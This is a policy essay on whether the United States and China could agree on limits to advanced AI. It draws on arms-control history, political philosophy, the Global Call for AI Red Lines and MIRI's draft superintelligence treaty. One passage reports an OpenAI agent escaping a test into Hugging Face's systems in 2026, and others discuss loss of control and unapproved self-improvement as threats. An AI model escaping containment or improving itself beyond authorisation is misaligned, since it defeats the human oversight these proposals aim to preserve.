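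The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted partly because states without nuclear weapons gain from it, even though it is unfair. The nuclear powers have poorly kept their promise to work toward disarmament, and several are enlarging their arsenals. China called the treaty discriminatory for years and joined only in 1992, as one of the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers. A similar bargain over AI might attract countries that have no frontier labs, if it gave them access to models. It would be a poor basis for a deal between the United States and China, because neither would accept the lower status.

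### A humanitarian norm under threat

The campaign against landmines began on ethical grounds, because mines kill civilians long after a war ends. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced only modest limits by 1996, so Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to negotiate a full ban outside it and return to Ottawa in 14 months to sign. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed in December 1997. Members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their land within ten. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

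Most members of the Mine Ban Treaty complied with little outside inspection. Landmine Monitor (2025) counts 94 states that finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines, while Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines. The norm against mines also seems to have influenced some states outside the treaty. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States produced no new mines after the treaty and used mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

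The treaty banning land mines was much less effective where states felt in danger. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, followed by Finland and Poland early in 2026, and all five cited the threat from Russia. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Ukraine said it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty's terms do not allow this. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted many American restrictions on mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 162 states remain bound. It also describes new mine use by Ukraine, which is a member, and by Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, which never joined.

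The departing governments showed little sign of having changed their minds about the ethics. *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, affirms the country's commitment to the convention's humanitarian aims and promises more help with clearing mines. But the governments now faced more danger from a neighbour that had never accepted the ban. The exit rules may also have encouraged Finland and the others to leave early, because a member can't withdraw while it is at war.

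### Limiting danger without limiting arms

The hotline agreement of 1963 between Washington and Moscow set no limits on either side's weapons. It followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages between the two governments took hours to arrive. The agreement set up a teleprinter link, which both governments used during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain their intentions. After an attack on an American ship, for example, Lyndon Johnson told Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the area.

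The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other, to use common signals, and to warn of dangerous exercises. Their officers met about once a year to go through complaints, usually without publicity. Serious incidents became much rarer, and the meetings continued through several crises. But the rules could not prevent deliberate collisions, as when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988 to protest against their presence there.

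Both agreements worked because each side feared an accidental war more than it wanted the freedom to behave recklessly. They also depended on people being willing to answer when the other side made contact. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 could fail in the same way.

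### What carries over to AI

The four treaties are too few to tell how often ethics matters. But one case of enemies keeping a deal is enough to show that shared values are not necessary, and the Soviet germ programme shows that they are not sufficient. Both points apply to any technology, so American and Chinese disagreements over surveillance or free speech do not by themselves rule out a limit on AI, and a joint declaration of principles would not guarantee one.

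The lessons about inspection are harder to apply to AI. An inspector with access to a model's weights could copy the whole model, whereas one who counts covered warheads can't take any away. Copying also makes violations harder to undo. The INF Treaty's members could destroy missiles and check the wreckage, but inspectors could not be sure they had found every copy of a model.

Civilian and military uses overlap at least as much in AI as they did in aviation or biology, so inspectors might need to visit many sites. Private ownership can both help and hinder an agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are safer at civilian sites with no security role, and many data centres fit that description better than a missile base does. But some of the companies that own data centres also serve armed forces, and the machines an inspector wants to check may hold their most valuable commercial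 secrets. Governments must also bind companies that did not negotiate the agreement and may lose money because of it.

Advanced chips are the best reason for optimism, because they resemble battleships more than germs. Few companies can make them, production depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, and training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips. A limit on chips might therefore need less intrusive checks than a limit on software. But chips are far easier to smuggle than battleships, and many have already been smuggled into China. Finke also points out that a cap on computing power would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. Similarly, the interwar navies saved money on battleships while other kinds of arming continued.

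Speed may be the greatest difference from earlier arms control. Spies had years to notice a battleship, whereas the fastest large AI data centre that Finke cites took about four months to build. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. The follower would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up, because it could no longer learn from the leader's new advances. But because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, after two years the follower would need less than six months. The leader would then have less time to respond to cheating, so it would need more monitoring.

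In Gan's main example, the pause can hold for about 19 months. Halving the resources needed for monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling them rules out a deal from the start. These figures come from an invented scenario, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact durations. The model also counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Including the secrets that monitoring might expose would probably make a pause harder to sustain. A limit that also stopped the growth in chips would let the pause hold for longer.

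China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear forces, which is another reason for caution about the nuclear comparison. In February 2026 its disarmament ambassador said that China would not join disarmament talks "at this stage", and that the United States and Russia should make cuts first because they have far more weapons. China could make the same argument about chips, since the United States has several times as many. The American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal when the two countries agreed to their main treaties, so equal limits restricted both sides to a similar degree.

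Those treaties also took a long time to negotiate, and AI may advance too quickly for talks of that length. The INF negotiators took about seven years, including a long breakdown in talks, to agree on missile limits and on inspections that both sides considered safe. American and Chinese engineers could begin designing such inspections for AI now, before their governments agree on any limit.

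## Can states that disagree about ethics agree on shared limits?

The Cold War treaties show that enemies can agree to limit weapons, but several of those treaties ended when one side's interests changed. The lead in AI could shift much faster than the nuclear balance did, so it matters what would keep states in an agreement after the lead changes. Philosophers and lawyers have studied a similar problem within countries, where people with incompatible beliefs have to live under common rules.

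### Three accounts of agreement

The philosopher John Rawls asked how people with opposed beliefs can accept the same rule. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) begins with the modus vivendi, a truce based on interests. His example is a treaty between two rival states, which choose terms that neither would gain by breaking. Each state complies out of self-interest, which includes wanting a reputation for honouring treaties, but either may pursue its own goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

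In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the rule for its own moral reasons. A religious believer might support toleration because faith must be free, while a follower of Immanuel Kant might support it because people should govern their own lives. Rawls tests for such a consensus by asking whether support would survive a shift in power. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test. Both believed rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either would have abandoned toleration once dominant.

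For example, two states might agree not to build a certain AI system, with each valuing the agreement at 4. While they are equally advanced, breaking it is worth 3 to each, so both comply. Then one state takes the lead, and breaking the agreement becomes worth 5 to it. If it considers only its own interest, it builds the system. If it also thinks the system is wrong, and counts building it as a loss of 2, breaking the agreement is worth only 3 and it still complies. But if its lead raised the value of breaking the agreement to 7, it would build the system even after subtracting that loss, because the remaining 5 is more than 4.

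Rawls hoped for something firmer because he thought shared political values would normally outweigh whatever opposed them. Governments seem to behave more like the state in the example. Fear of Russia outweighed moral objections to mines when five European countries left the Mine Ban Treaty. A rival also can't see how strong a government's convictions are. The Soviet Union publicly condemned germ weapons while building them.

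Rawls was writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy and left relations between states for later. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* notes that his writings on the law of peoples extended his theory to liberal foreign policy. But his account of how a truce becomes a consensus among citizens also suggests how states might come to agree on limits. Most people's beliefs are loose enough for them to value an arrangement before asking whether it fits their doctrine. When they see others deliberately doing their part, they start to trust them, and the trust grows as cooperation keeps working.

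Rawls expected a truce between groups with different values to take generations to grow into agreement on principles, but American and Chinese AI labs are only months apart in capability. At first, the two governments can therefore count on a truce at most. It could last, because the prospect of losing future cooperation can deter cheating as long as neither side expects a decisive lead.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For instance, two judges might both find a search illegal, though one cares about privacy and the other about limiting the power of the police. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional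 Law*, distinguishes this from agreement on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", among people who disagree about what it requires in practice.

An incompletely theorised agreement can rest on interests, morals or both, so it withstands a shift in power no better than those reasons do. When circumstances change, the parties also have no shared principle for extending the rule to new cases, because they never agreed on why they had it. Within a country, a court can decide what the rule now means, but the United States and China have no court that both would obey.

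In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy to unite researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, with those who worry about much more advanced AI. They recommend setting theory aside when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. Both groups could support international rules on military AI, for example, without settling which dangers matter most.

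They also warn that such agreements can fail in three ways:

- As AI changes, an agreement may suddenly break down, because nobody worked out where it stopped applying.
- A quick deal may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy.
- The parties may agree only on vague principles, which Stix and Maas call a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome because it discourages debate without producing any action.

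To avoid vagueness, they propose agreeing on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests, instead of a promise to develop AI responsibly. This seems right for states too. But the two groups of researchers both wanted AI policy to go well and had no reason to fear conquest by each other, so they could agree much more easily than the United States and China can.

### How much is misunderstanding?

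States may disagree about values less than they appear to. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* that people often underestimate how much of the mistrust between East Asia and the West comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement. The team included British and Chinese researchers and drew on a July 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan.

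Privacy is one of their main examples. Westerners often assume that China cares little about it, though in November 2019 Chinese regulators banned 100 apps that failed to meet data privacy standards. Chinese observers tend to equate the West with the United States and overlook how different European privacy rules are.

Their other main example is China's social credit system. The researchers found that it was a set of separate schemes, not the single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens that Western commentators often described. Financial institutions gave most of the scores, and many of the measures targeted fraud and corruption in local government. Such errors are harder to correct because few Western researchers read Chinese, though Chinese researchers usually read English.

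The team also identified real disagreements about the relationship between the individual, society and the state, how closely the civilian and military sectors are integrated, and some matters of social policy. The first bears directly on surveillance and censorship. The second affects whether Americans will believe that a Chinese company's model is purely civilian.

The team's practical advice is mostly for academics. They recommend publishing key documents in several languages, exchanging researchers and running joint projects, such as comparing what each society hopes for and fears from AI. They also want scholars from different cultures to work out together which issues need a common rule. Standards for AI in health care could reasonably vary by region, whereas automated targeting in war affects other countries and needs international agreement. In 2025 two of the researchers, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh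 and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, put some of this advice into practice by inaugurating AIR Net (2025), an international research network on AI governance.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues make a good case that the misunderstandings exist, but they offer less evidence that the misunderstandings matter more than people suppose. They did not measure the effect on trust, and scholars who attend a workshop on cooperation are probably unusually keen on it. Someone who learns how social credit really works may still object to China's use of AI to track Uyghurs, which the paper lists among the controversial uses.

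Today's disputes over chips and distillation also seem to involve little misunderstanding, since each government has a fairly good idea of what the other wants. The team cites the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that states can agree without a consensus on fundamental ethics, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

### Where Chinese and Western scientists agree

Scientists have gone further than their governments in agreeing on limits. In October 2023, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have since met five times, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024)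 that, among other limits, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Their London declaration of 2026 deals with the potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines brought in many more people, with signatures from more than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations. The campaign began in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, and asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Chinese signatories include Yao, Zhang, Zeng, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the company Z.ai. Western signatories include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton.

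The campaign gives examples of red lines but does not endorse any particular one, which probably made it easier to sign. Its workshops are somewhat better evidence of overlap. The organisers held six in five countries and report that participants raised the same six dangers each time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
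- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- harm to children.

Mass surveillance is not on that list, although the campaign includes it among its example red lines. Its absence fits the idea that people from different political systems agree most easily about dangers that cross borders. But the organisers chose whom to invite and are reporting on their own campaign.

Scientists' views can reach the officials who set policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI safety association to the worries of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Leading Chinese figures helped make safety a legitimate subject for policy by attending the Bletchley summit and signing a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

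Chinese diplomats have made similar statements. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* summarises a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The memo quotes China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, telling the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection doesn't show how common such views are in Beijing.

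By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any red lines of the kind the campaign wanted. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general was still asking for safeguards within a year on 24 November.

### Seven possible limits

If scientists agree on a limit but governments do not, the cause may be differing values, distrust or national interest. The table gives the main obstacle to each of seven limits, judged by what would make a reluctant government accept that limit.

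| Possible limit | Where the United States, China and the EU stand | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Washington, Beijing and Paris all want humans to decide | Distrust |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Several EU members want a treaty, the United States opposes one, and China backs only a very narrow ban | Interest |
| No help with biological weapons | All oppose such help | Distrust |
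| No systems that escape human control | All worry about it to some degree, but only the EU has broad binding duties | Distrust |
| No mass surveillance | The EU restricts it most, and China relies on it | Values |
| No political manipulation | Each has a different idea of what manipulation is | Values |
| A cap on frontier training | None has accepted one | Interest |

The governments already agree that humans should control the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The United States and China said so in a 2024 statement, and France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, made a similar commitment with the United States and Britain in 2022. They still distrust each other, because no nuclear state will let a rival examine its command system to see what the software does. That distrust does limited harm here, since each leader has other reasons not to hand the decision to AI. A wider rule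 that also kept AI out of missile warning would be harder to agree on, because armed forces want the speed it offers.

Even friendly governments disagree about the morality of autonomous attacks on people, but the Geneva talks suggest that military interest is the larger obstacle to shared limits. China's statements, for example, differ from its policy. Zhang told the Security Council in the same 2023 briefing that states should ensure "autonomous machine killing does not occur", but at the CCW China has defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly.

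No government defends helping terrorists make a plague. China's safety framework warns about it, the EU's code of practice for frontier models treats it as a systemic risk, and the American action plan calls for testing models for such dangers. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the research centre Tsinghua CISS, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. The Chinese version, on the centre's website, names AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as the natural places to start. Xiao thinks the main obstacle is political, not technical, and that talks need a minimum of trust, which means no new sanctions or technology restrictions beforehand. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit.

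National interests also matter in the biological case. People who download an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A strict rule might therefore forbid companies to publish their most capable models, which would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. China might accept a rule that applied only to models that had failed an agreed test. It would also want some assurance about closed American models, which its experts can't examine in the same way.

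Any government ought to want AI systems kept under human control. Xiao cites reports that an open Chinese model from Zhipu helped bring an OpenAI agent under control after it escaped from a test into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. China Daily reports that 17 Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments. But each side fears that the other will accept a little more risk to move faster, and the riskiest work takes place inside laboratories where outsiders can't see it.

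A rule on self-improvement would also need precise wording. One of the Global Call's examples would prohibit systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". Zhipu signed the call under its international name, Z.ai, and also wants its next model to train itself fully. These positions are compatible if a manager can authorise the whole process once, at the start, but not if a person has to approve each step. As automated research becomes more valuable to the labs, their interest in it may replace distrust as the main obstacle.

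Surveillance is different, because better inspection would not persuade the Chinese government to give it up. The Global Call points out that all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. China was among them, but its police kept their cameras. The United States was not a member at the time. The disagreement is about what a government owes its citizens, though rulers everywhere also have an interest in watching people. Domestic surveillance poses little threat to a country's rivals, however, so leaving this limit out of an agreement would not speed up an arms race much.

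A common rule on political manipulation would have to reconcile the EU's ban on harmful deception with American free speech law and China's requirement to uphold socialist values. A narrower promise not to interfere in each other's politics could still run into these differences, because Beijing might count an accurate foreign chatbot answer about the Tiananmen Square killings as interference, while Americans would call it speech. The governments might get further by banning fake accounts that pose as another country's citizens, since agreement would depend less on shared values. But governments find such accounts useful and can easily deny running them.

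Caps on frontier training come closest to restraining the race. The EU imposes extra duties on models above a compute threshold but doesn't forbid anyone to build them. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, Global Times, 2026). His position is partly a matter of principle, since his administration dislikes international control of any kind. But national interest is the larger obstacle, because each of the simplest caps would favour one side. The two sides would still distrust each other even if they found terms that suited both.

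Ethical disagreement is therefore the main obstacle to only two of the seven limits, and those two mostly concern how governments treat their own people. This judgement rests on public positions, which governments choose with an audience in mind. Ethical disagreement also hinders agreement indirectly, by increasing enmity and making a rival's promises harder to believe.

### The case against thin agreements

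Vague words can make two governments appear to agree when they do not. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong raises a related worry that rules acceptable to everyone will have no moral content left. They reply that a norm can be sturdier when several traditions support it, and cite the philosopher Charles Taylor's argument that Buddhism and Western philosophy can ground the same human rights. But such support makes a norm sturdier only if the parties mean the same thing by it.

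Before anyone signs, negotiators could ask each side to classify the same cases. For example, does one approval cover a month of automated training, and may a drone attack an infantryman if its operator chose only the area? Different answers would reveal the disagreement while it was still easy to fix. The parties would also need common rules of evidence, without which Rawls considered an agreement on principles "worthless". The drawback is that some deals, probably including the new CCW mandate, survive only as long as nobody asks such questions. Such a deal may keep people talking, but governments should not count it as a limit.

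Critics also complain that governments use ethics as a pretext for rivalry. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues quote Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the US State Department, who in 2019 described competition with China as "a fight with a really different civilization and a different ideology". Someone who thinks this way can treat any Chinese practice as a reason to race. Reciprocity is a good test of sincerity, because a government that sincerely objects to its rival's surveillance or propaganda should be willing to accept the same limit on its own agencies.

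A principle can be useful even if a government adopts it insincerely, because others can hold the government to it. Senator Ruben Gallego did this when he used the Pentagon's own directive to criticise American diplomacy in Geneva. Narrow technical limits also leave less room for pretexts, since a model either passes or fails an agreed biological test, regardless of its makers' views on democracy.

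Many governments fear that a few powers will decide for everyone. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A pact between the United States and China could add two governments to that handful without giving anyone else a say. It could also protect their lead in the name of safety, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the status of five nuclear powers.

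In the pact's defence, only the states that build frontier AI would have to stop, and people everywhere would benefit if they did. Waiting for every country to agree would also give each one a veto. But these arguments support only limits that the powers place on themselves. If they want to restrict what Brazil or Kenya may build, those countries should help write the rules. Outsiders also need a way to know whether the powers are complying, and Türk has called for independent verification as well as common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Even with these measures, a small state would have less influence than China.

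The most serious objection is that narrow deals abandon human rights. A Uyghur whom the police track with cameras gains no freedom from an agreement on biological weapons. Governments that need Beijing's cooperation may also criticise it less. The free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 saw a similar danger at the UN. In *UN*, its statement on a General Assembly resolution about AI and sustainable development, it called for a further resolution within the UN's human rights system and objected that states had bypassed the Assembly's usual committee process.

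The best reply is that refusing a safety deal would not free anyone either. If China will not relax its surveillance in exchange for limits on dangerous AI, demanding that it do so would block the deal without reducing surveillance. People would remain exposed to dangers such as an engineered pandemic, which would kill them whatever rights they had. Governments can also pursue safety and human rights separately. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972 and then, with 33 other states, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which included commitments on human rights. Dissidents in Moscow formed a group to monitor those commitments, and Western governments took up their cause while arms talks continued, though the Soviet authorities still jailed many of the group's members.

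The reply is weaker when a deal requires silence about abuses or the sale of technology that would help commit them. Chips that train a safer chatbot can also run a police force's face recognition. Negotiators who offered China more chips in return for safety commitments would therefore have to consider who else would use them, and might do better to offer something else.

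## What would a treaty limiting advanced AI contain?

No government has accepted a cap on frontier training, but researchers outside government have drafted treaties that would impose one. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping, but they admit the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

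### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the agreement through a two-member Executive Council, where every decision would need both members' consent. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency its director could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Other states could join and suggest amendments, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them.

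The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It limits compute because nobody can safely test for that ability or reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
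| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The ban would apply to training runs that use more than a tenth of the computation at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the permitted amount. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train larger successors.

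A limit on training works only if governments know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An appendix sets deadlines for finding larger clusters.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Deadline for finding it | Time the smallest such cluster needs to reach 10^24 |
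| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines roughly match the time each group would need to complete a forbidden run, but the largest clusters in each group could finish before their deadline. A cluster of 9,000 chips would need little more than a day and would have until day 10. The main text also gives governments only 120 days to register everything, so negotiators would have to settle which timetable applies.

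Chip factories could keep operating under monitoring, and the council could cap their annual output. Research restrictions would be more controversial. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, and 16 chips could train it in nine days. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

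Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but necessary here. The restrictions would be hard to reconcile with American free speech law. The main American precedent is a rule that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is constitutional.

States that did not join could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need permission to buy other advanced chips, including many used in phones. If sanctions failed to stop a state from working towards superintelligence, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from hacking to military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A state outside the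 agreement would not be bound by that promise and might have nuclear weapons.

The draft is weakest where its two leading members, the United States and China, distrust each other. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the council's consent, so either country could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and on the inspectors already at declared sites.

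The treaty would be designed to make leaving hard. A member must give 12 months' notice, then disable its large chip clusters or hand them over to a custodian that the council approves. After that it could still face Protective Actions. Under these terms, the United States would have to let China help decide what happens to the American AI industry, and it is hard to imagine either power complying. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that let each country shut down the other's chips, or data centres placed in third countries that could seize them.

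They also describe how the two governments might get there in six stages:

1. They declare some uses of AI off limits, promise not to be the first to attack power grids or hospitals with AI-driven hacking, and start tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
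4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for unemployment and abuses of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence with safeguards in place.

As of December 2026, the United States and China have done parts of the first two stages, with their statement on nuclear weapons and their planned incident channel. Bargaining over who gives up what doesn't begin until stage three, so progress to date gives little indication of whether the plan would work.

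### What the treaty is for, and how it ends

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They think this could take decades. Critics worry that a pause would never end. That worry is reasonable because anyone who benefits from the restrictions will look for reasons to keep them.

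Finke argues that the parties can recognise the right moment to lift a cap only if they agree on why they adopted it. Their reason might be fear of AI that escapes control, the failure of nuclear deterrence, engineered pandemics or mass unemployment. The need for a shared reason is a problem for an incompletely theorised agreement. Suppose that the United States signs because it fears losing control of AI, and China signs because it fears American dominance. If researchers then solved the control problem, the United States would want to lift the cap, but China would have as much reason as before to keep it.

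Finke compares seven kinds of exit from a treaty by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can check them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have precedents. A fixed expiry date is familiar and easy to check, but it may arrive before AI is safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to speed up development once it does. Finke rates only a condition based on progress in safety highly for accuracy, but such a condition is hard to write because tests can miss flaws. In one trial, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding an input that produced harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

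Finke recommends a cap that ends after five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A state could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, chiefly so that members could respond if an outsider started building a frontier data centre.

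The two proposals differ most in what happens when the parties disagree. Under the MIRI draft, the cap stays until both powers agree to lift it, so the more cautious one decides, while under Finke's it lapses unless both agree to keep it, so the more impatient one decides. Finke's version addresses the fear of an endless pause but risks ending the pause too soon. Raising the cap in small steps, which Finke also envisages, would make each disagreement less dangerous.

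Whether five years is long enough depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises both a ceiling on the monthly risk of losing control of AI and a deadline for each advance. The scenario starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, getting from there to AI that beats the best human experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, so the structure of the argument matters more than the numbers.

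1. Without protection, the final model is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits. Safety research must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times.
2. If a lab puts all its compute into safety research, this takes about 17.2 months.
3. A deadline that allows 12 months of delay leaves 30 months in total.
4. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2 / 30, or 57%, as productive as the scenario assumes.

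Even 57% is a minimum, because the lab also needs compute for development. Gan's main solution is for the lab to do only safety research at first, then follow its original development path later. Compute quadruples every year in the scenario, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this works, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years.

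Until someone knows how productive safety research is, states can't reliably promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline in a treaty. The risk ceiling seems the better choice when the main rivals have both signed. In Gan's model, the deadline exists because a rival would otherwise catch up, and an agreement that binds the rival removes much of the reason for it.

A risk ceiling needs assessors who can measure the danger, and no one can yet tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk. The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company to a 1% chance of catastrophe a month, which would still allow a single company an 11% chance over a year. Compute is a poor measure of risk, but inspectors could check whether a company had exceeded a compute cap.

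### Rival designs

The AI Futures Project itself proposes the closest alternative to a halt. Its Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime with China its most essential part. Supporters of a controlled slowdown hope that more capable models could do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early versions of such models may be unable to solve the safety problem, and that nobody could be sure of their loyalty.

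Other designs rely on different reasons for states to comply.

| Design | Who must join | What holds members in | What happens when one leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Access to chips, and the threat of sanctions or attack | It must give up its large chip clusters and may face attack |
| Inspection agency | States with large data centres or chip factories | Access to technology, and assurance about rivals | Inspectors go home and other states decide how to respond |
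| Joint development | All states with frontier labs | A share in AI that they would otherwise have to race for | It loses access but keeps its scientists and what they learned |
| Coalition led by one power | The leader and the allies that control the chip supply | Chips, models and military protection | The rival may gain a supplier |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Nobody signs, but each rival must be able to spy on and sabotage the others | Fear of attack | Nobody can leave, and a state that races invites sabotage |

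An inspection agency like the IAEA would let countries build AI separately and check that they stayed within agreed limits. MIRI's proposed technical body is a version of this, but the United States and China would control it and could check its findings with their own intelligence services. A more independent agency would reassure smaller states, though the two powers would probably trust it less. It would also depend on its members to act on its findings, just as the IAEA depended on its members to act on North Korea.

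Joint development would end the race between its members, but Finke points out that it would need coordination that may be unprecedented, and that a successful project could become powerful relative to any single member. If the treaty required a particular state to take part before the cap could end, that state could keep the cap in place by staying out. Ethical differences would also matter more than under a cap, because partners in a joint project would have to decide whom their AI obeys and what it may say, while states can agree not to build an AI without settling those questions.

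A coalition led by one power needs the fewest signatures. It would try to win the race and then set the rules. A US congressional commission has recommended the most extreme version, in which the United States would build superintelligence in a new Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises the same objection as Katzke and Futerman, that a rival might attack first. It adds that China could watch the project's site by satellite, and that many of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

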